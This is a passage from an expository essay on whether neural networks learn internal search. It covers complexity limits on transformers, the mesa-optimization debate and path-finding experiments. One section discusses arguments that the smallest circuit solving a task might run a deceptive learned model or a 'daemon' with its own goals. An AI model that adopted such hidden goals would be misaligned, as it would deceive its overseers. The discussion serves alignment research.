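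P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the third row allows about 10 written tokens and the fourth about 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which those 10 tokens would help. Their construction for deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets needs about the square of the input length, or a million tokens here. They also say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical.

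The limits in the first three rows hold for transformers in general, at the stated precision. The log-precision constructions need further assumptions: each attention head gives equal weight to all the positions it selects, a position cannot attend to itself, and a layer can normalize part of its input separately. Actual transformers differ slightly on each point. Feng and colleagues (2023), cited by Merrill and Sabharwal, showed that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve otherwise.

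He and colleagues prove that a token loop with any fixed cap is still within TC0. In their experiments with the cups, only models that wrote one step per rearrangement solved the task.

### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Deciding whether a route exists is a simple kind of planning, in which each move has only one possible result. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the rewards. Planning means finding the actions that maximize expected total reward.

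Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a Markov decision process is P-complete. This means the problem is in P, and any other problem in P can be easily translated into it. If shallow circuits could plan in every Markov decision process, they could therefore solve every problem in P, and few theorists believe they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a reason to think that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

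The standard planning method takes 100 rounds to plan 100 moves. It finds the value of every state with one move left, uses those values to find the values with two moves left, and so on, comparing the available actions each time. If every action had just one possible result, the doubling method from the grid example would need only 7 rounds, because the best 100-move route between two states is made of two best 50-move routes. With chance involved, the first 50 moves may end in any of many states. The best first half depends on the values of those states, which the program cannot compute until it has planned the second half.

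A token loop can run the standard method from beginning to end. The problem is in P, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, some weights solve it with a polynomial number of written tokens. If the conjecture about P and shallow circuits is true, this is the clearest case in which the choice of machine determines whether an exact planner is a candidate for the bounded-optimal program.

### Which separations are still conjectures

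Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. The larger classes in this section may still be equal, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026.

One of these was VP ≠ VNP, for which Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on November 23. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of processing bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*. It says that polynomial-size circuits of depth around (log n)² cannot count the solutions to NP problems, which are problems whose solutions are easy to check. The new theorem does not imply this, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than Boolean ones. A related open problem is whether P differs from NC, the class of problems with polynomial-size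 circuits whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n. It must still be open because counting solutions is at least as hard as anything in P, so a proof that P ≠ NC would also have proved the Boolean statement.

The separation of TC0 from P also appears to be open. Proving that a problem lies outside TC0 requires showing that the size of its circuits outgrows every power of n at every constant depth. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, August 2026) proves a lower bound of nearly n³ wires, but only for threshold circuits of depth two and a very hard function. Bounds are weaker still when depth is unrestricted. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November proof that circuits for checking a list for duplicates need size of at least n times a power of log n, the first bound of its kind to exceed a constant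 multiple of n.

P ≠ NP is also unproved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson, another complexity theorist, says he is 96% confident that it is true and does not rule out a proof within weeks. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also believes it is true but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. But widely used conjectures can fail. Aaronson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard NP problem grows exponentially.

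### Searching a graph with few layers

Despite these limits, a shallow network can run small searches. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. The network reads a list of one-way connections among N nodes and writes out the search, including the steps back, one node per token. The token loop as a whole performs a basic internal search, evaluating a path only by whether it reaches the goal, while a single forward pass makes only one move of that search.

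Ma and Sojoudi first prove that one layer is poorly suited to even a basic part of this task, finding the node that the current one leads to. They measure a layer's size as its number of attention heads times its width times its precision, which is the number of bits the layer can deliver to one position. Each connection appears in the input as a source followed by a target, and with only one layer, the position holding the target has no access to the source beside it. The position that chooses the next move must therefore receive enough information to recover the target of any connection. This takes on the order of M bits for M connections, and a dense graph has on the order of N² connections.

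A second layer removes the problem because the first layer can copy each token into the position after it, so that every target sits with its source. One attention head in the second layer gives a high score to nodes that the current node leads to and cancels the score of those already visited. Another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and steps back if not. The size needed falls to the order of N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. The saving is in how much a layer has to deliver to one position, and Ma and Sojoudi claim no advantage in running time or number of weights.

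Extra layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can compute which neighbours lead to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) moves, which is 2 moves for 3 layers, 5 for 5 layers and 129 for 10 layers.

The exponential growth comes from the same doubling as in the grid example. For each node, the network stores the set of nodes within reach. The next layer combines the stored sets of all the nodes in that set, which doubles the range. The first two layers prepare the sets for one move and the last layer chooses, which leaves k − 3 layers for doubling. In the grid with the 53-move corridor, nine layers would be enough to detect the exit from the far end, since their range is 65 moves.

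No fixed number of layers works for graphs of every size, but doubling the number of nodes requires only one more layer. A route in a graph of 1,000 nodes never needs more than 999 moves, and 13 layers are enough to search 1,025 moves ahead. A theorem about what fixed-depth networks cannot do at *every* size therefore does not rule out an exact search of quite a large map by a network of ordinary depth.

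The drawback is that the network's width grows with N, because it stores each set as a list with one entry per node. The whole graph also has to be in the input. That is reasonable for a street map but not for chess, where the nodes would be positions and there are far too many to list. The construction also lets every token attend to every other, whereas in most language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Finally, it checks only whether the goal is within range, so the network may choose a longer route over a shorter one.

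Ma and Sojoudi also show that training can produce the two-layer version. They fixed the first layer and trained the second to imitate depth-first search on one 16-node graph, with its nodes relabelled at random. When they tested it on 300 random graphs, its errors shrank at the rate they had predicted. But the training data consisted of written-out searches, and the starting weights were chosen to suit the analysis. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn search from examples by gradient descent, but leaves open whether training would favour search over another way of finding routes.

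### The limits of a learned heuristic

If a graph is too large to write down, a program might instead store a way to estimate distances in it. The A* algorithm ranks partial routes by their length so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance. With perfect estimates, it follows a shortest route and looks only at the states next to it. If a network of modest size could learn such estimates, the program would need almost no search.

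Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The (Un)Scalability of Informed Heuristic Function Estimation in NP-Hard Search Problems*, prove that a polynomial-size circuit probably cannot always estimate the remaining cost with an error below 1/2 in NP-complete route problems with whole-number costs. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Rounding such an estimate would give the exact cost, so A* could use the circuit to solve the problem in polynomial time. NP would then lie in P/poly, which is thought unlikely.

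P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no limit on the effort spent designing it. Most theorists believe that NP is not in P/poly. If they are right, a network with perfect estimates must grow faster than any power of the problem's size. Better training would not remove this limit, because it applies to every possible setting of the weights.

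Pendurkar and colleagues cite a result by Helmert and Röger (2008) that A* may have to examine exponentially many states even if its estimates are never off by more than a small constant. But they also describe DeepCubeA, which uses a learned, imperfect heuristic to solve Rubik's cubes and examines fewer states than programs with specially designed heuristics. In their own experiments on three NP-hard problems, the networks needed to fit perfect estimates grew quickly with problem size, though the researchers could not be sure they had found the smallest such networks.

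The theorem does not favour internal search. A polynomial-size network that solved the same problems by searching inside its layers would also put NP in P/poly. A token loop restricted to polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, so it faces a similar barrier. As in Jonsson and colleagues' theorem about planning programs, search has an advantage if the machine has far more time than memory.

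The difficulty also depends on what the utility function rewards. Pendurkar and colleagues give rearranging blocks in the *fewest* moves as an example of an NP-hard problem. Blockhead's small circuit was enough for copying stacks because it didn't have to minimize the number of moves.

### From worst cases to the best program

Most of these theorems are about solving every instance exactly, while bounded optimality is about average scores. He and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks by how well shallow circuits can do on average. On some tasks, shallow circuits fail on at least a fixed share of inputs. On others, they do no better than guessing. On a third kind, no shallow circuit is right every time, but one is right on nearly all inputs. The cups task is one where shallow circuits can only guess, at least if TC0 is smaller than NC1. For Markov decision processes, P-completeness concerns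 the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often a shallow network would plan badly in the situations it actually encounters. Fortnow makes a similar point about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if neural networks handle the problems people care about perfectly well.

A task can also need many serial steps but no search. In the cups example, a program can always get the right answer by writing down the new order after each rearrangement, without considering alternatives. Reasoning tokens make this program and depth-first search possible, and the theorems about written steps apply equally to both.

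Even when a machine can search, the best program for it may search less than the machine allows. For example, if nearly all goals in the task environment are within five moves, Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs only five layers, and a ten-layer network may score better by using the other five for something else.

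## Whether training selects search programs under a compute limit

A machine may be able to run a good search program that training never finds. AI safety researchers have debated since 2019 whether training tends to find programs that search. Much of the debate is about whether training favours short programs, fast programs, or neither.

### Search as a compressed policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the main argument that training favours search. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a program that stores one directly can be very long. A search procedure can be much shorter because it only has to contain a way of finding good actions. If training favours short programs, it should therefore tend to produce search.

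Their example is a program that has to output a path through one maze. Suppose the path has 10,000 junctions with two ways to turn at each. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a general path-finding routine might take 2,000 (both figures are invented). A training process that selects for the shortest program would produce the routine, which could solve every other maze even though training contained only one.

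But the list is faster because it gives each turn immediately, while the routine has to explore dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. Under a time penalty, it is better to work out good heuristics during training and store them.

How much a search saves also depends on the task. A few simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and random labels in a dataset can't be compressed. Chess has a vast number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Strong single-pass chess networks now exist, so researchers can check by looking inside them.

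### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues also give a small mathematical model, in which they measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so 10 bits pick out one policy in 1,024. Training can apply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy.

Training can use its bits to tune the policy for each kind of situation. It can also use some of them to build a program that does x bits of optimization itself every time it runs, which costs f(x) bits. The rest, P − f(x), has to be divided among all N kinds of situation, but the program can apply its own x bits in full to whichever situation it meets. Training therefore chooses the x that maximizes

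(P − f(x))/N + x

where f(x) cannot be more than P.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is 10x², which are again invented figures. The best x is then N/20, until training has no bits left to increase x further. The table gives the number of bits applied to each situation.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Total bits at best x | Total with no search | Best total if x can be at most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
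| 10 | 0.5 | 1,000.3 | 1,000 | 1,000.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 | 102.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 | 17.4 |

With 10 kinds of situation, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, training spends all its bits on building the search.

Hubinger and colleagues note that x, the number of bits the learned program gets from search, must have some maximum because the program has limited computing power. The choice of machine matters because it affects that maximum. Getting 8 bits by trying every candidate means testing 256 of them, and getting 20 bits means testing about a million. With 1,000 kinds of situation and a limit of 8 bits, the best program gets 8 bits from search and 9.4 from tuned heuristics. A compute limit can therefore make the best program a mixture of search and heuristics instead of search alone.

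The results depend heavily on f. If each bit of run-time optimization instead required a fixed 50 bits of training, the best program would switch abruptly from no search when N is below 50 to as much search as possible when N is above 50.

The assumption that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy matters even more. If the 1,000 kinds fall into 10 families, and one heuristic works throughout each family, then N is effectively 10 and search again adds almost no benefit. Chapman's block-stacking program handled about 10^56 arrangements with a single routine. Diversity should therefore be measured by the number of different heuristics a program would need, which is hard to count in advance. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model relies on questionable simplifications.

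The model also assumes that heuristics and search compete for the same training, although each can make the other more useful. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) contains a theorem about systems that try possible solutions in an order set by a learned model. If the learned model can describe the right solution in Δ fewer bits, the system finds it 2^Δ times as fast. Training that saves 12 bits would cut a search through a million candidates to about 256, which would fit within the limit in the table.

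### Which machines make search more likely

Hubinger and colleagues expect the architecture to strongly affect whether training produces a mesa-optimizer. A model that learns a separate output for every input can never be one. Training is more likely to find an algorithm that optimizes if the architecture can run a wider range of algorithms, so they consider recurrent networks better candidates than networks with less flexible computation.

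They also expect stored state to favour search. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a computation, which weakens the implicit penalty on slow programs. They had recurrent networks in mind, but a token loop has the same advantage. But they suggest that if designers build a search routine into the system, learning another one could be less beneficial.

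### Whether the smallest circuit can search

If pressure for speed works against search, extreme pressure might rule search out. Hubinger and colleagues make a speculative conjecture of this kind, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related problem in *Open question*. Someone who picks an algorithm because it predicted well in the past might get what he calls a daemon, an agent with its own goals that predicts well only while doing so serves those goals. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuits are free of daemons. One reason to think so is that a daemon has to work out why it should do the task as well as how to do it, and the smallest circuit has no spare gates for the extra reasoning.

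The part of the conjecture about depth is easier to settle. If gates can take any number of inputs, a lookup table needs only three layers, one each of NOT, AND and OR gates, so a search is unlikely to be shallower. The harder question is whether the circuit with the fewest gates can search.

Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that even the smallest circuit may be unsafe. He starts with a set of tasks, such as classifying an image given some labelled examples. He assumes that the smallest circuit that can handle them all trains a model on the examples and then runs it, and that on at least one task that model is deceptive.

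He then combines the set into one large task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest to reach the required score on both. The smallest circuit for this single task therefore sometimes runs a deceptive model. The smallest circuit for *finding* a model need not find the smallest model, so pressure to make the outer program efficient may not make the inner one efficient.

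Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit would learn or search, so this argument does not establish it. The step that combines the tasks works for any property a circuit might have on some input, so it is not evidence that the circuit learns or searches.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the assumption. He argued that although people use machine learning when they do not know how to write a good program directly, the fastest program could be one that nobody knows how to write. It could identify the task and go straight to a stored policy for it. In his view, if efficiency removes the extra computation needed for deception, it should also remove search and leave only the result.

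Hubinger replied that stored answers take up gates too, and that some sets of tasks are too large for them, such as finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. He doubted that anything could do much better on these than repeatedly moving downhill. Shah agreed that a table of stored answers would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good heuristics that solve the problem directly to beat general-purpose optimization.

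Neither of them proved his case. Even for a single task, that would require the kind of lower bound on circuit size that complexity theorists can rarely prove.

### Vendrov's objection and Wentworth's reply

Real training does not select for the smallest circuit or the shortest program, which was Ivan Vendrov's central objection to the compression argument in 2022. In his account, training adjusts a computation of at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results, to find the settings that give the best approximate answers. Steps used for search are unavailable for a better heuristic, so training favours search only if it improves accuracy more than the heuristic would.

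Vendrov thinks people expect search because human programmers prefer short programs, which are easier to write and check. The usual measure of program length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes something, however long that program takes to run. He suggests that the shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list until it is in order. Sorting 10 different items this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

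He made an exception for environments with few regularities, such as random mazes, where heuristics help little. He also thought evolution was a poor analogy. Genes must specify a brain indirectly and with limited information, which favors compact designs, while gradient descent sets each weight directly.

John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. Efficient searches rule out most plans without considering them, rather than listing complete plans and testing each one. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops may first look for a free hour, because time is scarce, and only then choose a shop near wherever they will be.

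A general way for a program to produce such shortcuts is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the original one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to explore first. Wentworth adds that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person with little free time can start by looking for a free hour whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday, so a few heuristics can serve many goals.

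His other argument is that search is recursive. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. If one procedure accepts any start and destination, the program can use it for all three problems, which takes less space than storing a separate procedure for each.

In a comment on the post, Vendrov agreed that general ways of generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*. He also agreed that recursion favours search, but only in recurrent architectures, which excluded the transformers popular at the time. He still rejected the argument from compression.

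The restriction to recurrent networks makes sense because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. If layer 10 contains a search procedure and layer 20 needs it for a subproblem, training has to build a second copy. A looped network can send the subproblem through the same weights again. A model that generates tokens in a loop can do the same if it writes the subproblem down. Generating 10,000 tokens also increases Vendrov's 50 serial steps to 500,000. His objection is therefore much stronger for a single forward pass than for the reasoning models that came later.

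Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Wentworth counts as search any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, pointed out that this definition seems to include the formula for fitting a straight line to data, which gives the best line without comparing any candidates. Training might therefore favour general problem-solving in Wentworth's sense without favouring internal search as defined here.

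### Spare capacity below the limit

Vendrov's objection assumes that search uses capacity that something else could use better. But the known-deadline theorem implies that a fixed budget doesn't directly favor faster programs among those that stay within it.

A compute limit can create indirect pressure against search if the network is full. A search that takes up a twentieth of every layer lowers accuracy only if the heuristics needed that space. The loss should be small in a network with plenty of spare capacity and large in one that is already short of it.

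In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) describes an idealized learner with this kind of hard limit. The learner treats every string of T bits as a program and gives them all the same starting probability. It then raises the probability of programs that predict the data well. The machine stops any program that exceeds a fixed number of steps or amount of memory.

Short programs have an advantage here even without a length penalty. If a program needs only C of the T bits, the remaining bits can take any values, so 2^(T−C) strings run it. Speed gives no advantage as long as a program stays within the compute limit.

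For example, suppose a search needs 200 bits and 45 steps, while a set of heuristics needs 260 bits and 10 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, the search starts out about 2^60 times as probable as the heuristics. With a limit of 40 steps, the machine stops the search before it finishes, leaving only the heuristics. The limit excludes programs that take too many steps, but does not favour the faster of two programs that finish within it.

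Even a factor of 2^60 matters little when there is a lot of data. Bushnaq proves that the learner's total prediction error, in bits, is at most the error of any program within the limits plus that program's length. Spread over a million examples, the 60-bit difference in length is 0.00006 bits per example, so the learner favors the heuristics if they predict better by more than that. With enough data, this learner does about as well as the best predictor that fits the machine, and its preference for short programs matters only when programs predict almost equally well.

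Bushnaq also shows when a change of machine makes little difference. A second machine can simulate the first, which adds only the length of the simulator to the bound on error. But simulating a program of t steps may take time proportional to t log t, which for 50 steps is about 280 steps times some constant. A machine with much more time can therefore do almost as well as the original, but this isn't guaranteed for a machine whose limit is only slightly higher.

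A token loop can come under real pressure for speed, because developers can reward short answers, as Wu and colleagues did for easy questions.

### Whether weight decay favours short programs

The compression argument also depends on training favouring short programs. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, might have this effect. In his exchange with Wentworth, Vendrov said that weight decay favours a low L2 norm, which depends on the sum of the squared weights, rather than a short description. Bushnaq replied that the two might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that this would be a crux for him.

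Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves something close to this equivalence for looped networks whose weights have a fixed precision. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible norm, measured in suitable units, approaches

K / log₂ K

as K grows. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need a norm of about 50,000.

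With fixed precision, every nonzero weight adds at least a fixed amount to the norm, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. Listing where those weights are gives a short description of the network. Conversely, Musat stores a program's text in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights and adds a small circuit that reads the text and runs it. The loop can continue for as long as the program needs, so a slow program doesn't require a larger norm than a fast one of the same length.

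Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, reaches a different result for residual networks, in which each layer has its own weights and adds its output to its input. His measure counts each weight according to its size and its effect on the output. In the regime he studies, where accurate approximations need very large circuits, a low value of this measure corresponds to a small circuit. A circuit needs separate gates for each repetition of a loop, so its size depends on how much computation a program does as well as on the program's length. Jacot says the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program mainly when the program's running time is much greater than its length.

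Many searches have short descriptions but perform many operations. Suppose a search has a 2,000-bit description and performs a million operations, while a set of heuristics has a 100,000-bit description and performs 100,000 operations. By Musat's formula, the search needs a norm of about 180 and the heuristics about 6,000, so the looped network favours the search. If each operation takes one gate, the heuristics make the smaller circuit, so pressure for small circuits favours them. Whether a preference for simplicity favours search can therefore depend on the machine.

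These results support weaker conclusions about real training than the example might suggest. Jacot guarantees only that minimizing his measure gives a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. In the example, that allows 10 billion gates, so it does not rule out the search. His measure also differs from ordinary weight decay. Musat's theorem sets no limit on running time, the limit Vendrov cares about. It also applies only to the best possible weights, not to those that training reaches.

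Experiments give mixed results. Small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, sometimes memorize their training examples first and learn a general method much later. Vendrov cites this as a case where weight decay slowly replaces memorization with an algorithm. The algorithm represents numbers as angles, adds them, scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. This is search only in the broad sense that rating every legal move in a game is search.

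*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common training penalties preserve a short, perfect program. The experiments started from small recurrent networks that already solved tasks such as matching brackets. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the networks and kept those that scored best under a given penalty.

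On simple brackets, the original network had a description of 113 bits. With a penalty on the L2 norm, the selected network had a description of 1,140 bits, and its error on new strings was 10.7% above the theoretical minimum. With a penalty on description length, the network stayed at 113 bits and its error was within 0.1% of the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent also moved away from perfect solutions on the three tasks where the researchers could use it, whether or not they penalized the weights.

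This does not contradict Musat's theorem. Abudy and colleagues allow weights to be high-precision fractions, so one small weight can hold a lot of information while adding little to the norm. Musat's fixed precision prevents that, and his link between weight decay and compression also requires a penalty of the right strength. The experimental tasks needed counting or memory but no search, so they test the preference for short programs but not the step from short programs to search.

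Wentworth had another reason to expect short programs, which does not depend on weight decay. If a program needs only a few of a network's weights, the others can take almost any values, so more settings of the weights produce that program and training is more likely to find one. Bushnaq formalizes this by defining a function's length as the negative logarithm of the share of settings that produce nearly the same outputs as the function. If one setting in 1,024 produces them, the length is 10 bits.

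By this measure too, search requires less on a machine that reuses its weights. Suppose one round of a search needs 1,000 particular weights and the search takes 20 rounds. Training has to set 1,000 weights correctly in a looped network, but 20,000 in an ordinary stack of layers unless it finds a shorter method.

Vendrov objected that if so many weights were free, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice the limit seemed to be about 2. Bushnaq replied that a program would already be much easier to find if half of the weights were free. He added that the freedom may lie in combinations of weights, so one could not just delete individual ones.

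It is still unclear how closely this measure tracks program length. Bushnaq suspects that some architectures do not favor short programs, and he could not prove that transformers with written reasoning do. Musat found another problem in very wide looped networks with independently chosen random weights. Either almost none of them have a small norm, or almost all of them never produce any output.

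### Whether gradient descent can reach a search program

Training might favor a search program and still fail to find it. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the score, so Hubinger and colleagues say it can reach a program only if a path of roughly steady improvement leads there. If the parts of a search that generate, evaluate and choose among candidates are useless without one another, training would not favor adding any one of them alone.

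But some searches may have useful intermediate stages. A network that can evaluate a chess position can use that evaluation to rate moves before it learns to look ahead. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction for searching a graph, each extra layer extends the range of the search, so a partly built version helps with nearby goals. These examples make a gradual path to search plausible but don't establish that training follows it.

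Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found that a training objective can favour a program that training fails to reach. They designed an objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions, and built by hand a compact solution to an algorithmic task. The objective favoured this solution, which also worked well on new inputs. But standard training methods failed to find any solution of this kind from random weights.

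General results on computation also suggest that training won't reliably find the simplest program. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every function, and Jacot notes that no known method of finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute force. He hopes to use his measure to prove that gradient descent can find an approximately smallest circuit, but he has not yet done so.

In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq suggests that gradient descent approximates his idealized learner with less compute, because its updates tend to be simple. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* raises the objection that a method which makes only local changes is typically a completely different learning algorithm. The idealized learner considers every program at once and never has to move from one to another, so its preference for short programs may not carry over to gradient descent.

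Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting human behaviour might lead a model to learn optimization, since people often compare options themselves. Human writing spells out many of these comparisons, which gives the token loop an advantage over a single pass. A language model can learn to continue a written comparison one token at a time, imitating each step, so it does not have to discover the whole procedure at once. If the model instead searches inside its layers, ordinary text gives it only the result to imitate.

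## Path-finding experiments with and without written reasoning

Researchers can use path-finding puzzles to compare planning inside one forward pass with planning in written reasoning, because they control exactly how many steps an answer takes.

### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle in which k branches of equal length lead out from a source node. The model reads the connections in random order, then the source and a target, which is the last node of one branch. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, ask only for the first node on the way to the target. Here is an example with three branches of three steps:

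| Source | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If the target is 8, the answer is 5. The model sees only a shuffled list, not the table: 1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 2–9, 6–0, 7–2, 5–1, 3–6. Nodes 2, 5 and 3 look alike in this list, since each connects to the source and to one other node. The node numbers are random and the branches are equally long, so unless the model connects 8 to 5, it can only guess and will be right a third of the time.

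One method is to trace the route back from the target, using the result of each step to find the next: 8 connects to 1, 1 connects to 5, and 5 connects to the source. Another method is to follow all the branches outward at once and see which one reaches 8. Only the second is internal search as defined here, because the first never considers more than one route. A correct answer is therefore evidence of a computation with several steps, but not necessarily of search.

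### How many steps training finds in one pass

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and scored only the final answer, so a model that got two steps right and the third wrong scored no better than one that guessed. They began with three steps, because in a two-step graph the answer is the node next to the target. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and went one step deeper whenever a model clearly beat chance for at least one of these branch counts.

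Guessing works better with fewer branches, so they convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

The experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch and larger language models that were fine-tuned, meaning that existing models were trained further on this puzzle. The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with sizes measured in billions of weights, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model.

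| Model | Training examples | Deepest graphs learned | Deepest graphs solved above chance after that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million weights) | 100,000 | 3 steps | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps | At least 5 steps |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps | At least 5 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps | 8 steps |
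| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps | 8 or 9 steps |

The last entry is uncertain because Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the overall limit, but their detailed results show GPT-4o scoring above chance at four steps beyond its training depth. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they tested it with its reasoning switched off. It reached five steps with no examples and seven with three solved examples in the prompt.

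GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the small transformer, which had 1.6 million weights, though the larger models did much better with ten branches. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o was trained on a thousandth as many examples.

The results at five steps are also uneven. Copies of GPT-4o trained on graphs with 2, 3, 5 or 10 branches learned to solve them, but the copy trained on graphs with 4 branches stayed at chance. The copy trained on 10 branches had near-perfect average skill across all branch numbers, including 4. So there are weights that solve the four-branch graphs, but training on those graphs did not produce them.

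The same thing happened with depth. Models trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. The best models trained on five-step graphs did beat chance at those depths, although their accuracy fell as the graphs got deeper.

During training, a model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which raised its accuracy to chance. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorize its training graphs, which did not help with new graphs.

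### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Two earlier studies seem to contradict these results, in opposite directions. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 model and the recurrent model Mamba all chose the correct branch no more often than chance, even though they fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to write the whole path, beginning at the source. During training, a model predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes. If the path begins with 7 and then 5, the model can find the next node by looking up what else 5 connects to. It soon learns this shortcut, and from then on it learns nothing from the later nodes about how to choose 5. Trained models that were started on a random branch nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the target.

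Mamba's failure suggests that changing the machine is not enough if the training signal stays the same. Changing the training helped. Some models learned the easier graphs when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier nodes during training, and models learned the task easily when they wrote the path in reverse, from target to source. Frydenlund also traces the failure to excess supervision in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) and gives several other ways to train ordinary language models on the task. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), transformers trained to predict two nodes at once learned to work backward from the target.

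Xu and colleagues avoided the shortcut by asking for the first node alone. They also tested shorter branches than Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose measurements of first-node accuracy used branches at least four steps long. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at four steps.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had much more success. They trained six-layer transformers on networks of one-way connections with up to 41 nodes, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. The training problems were spread evenly between those that required looking 1 step ahead and those that required up to 20. The model was nearly perfect in all the test settings, and Xu and colleagues credit it with at least 15 steps in a single pass. A model trained on problems of up to 12 steps could also solve those with 13 and 14, but no more.

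Xu and colleagues reconcile the three studies by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. When every training problem needs five steps, a network gets no useful signal until all five work. If some problems need only one or two steps, it can learn those first and then extend the method.

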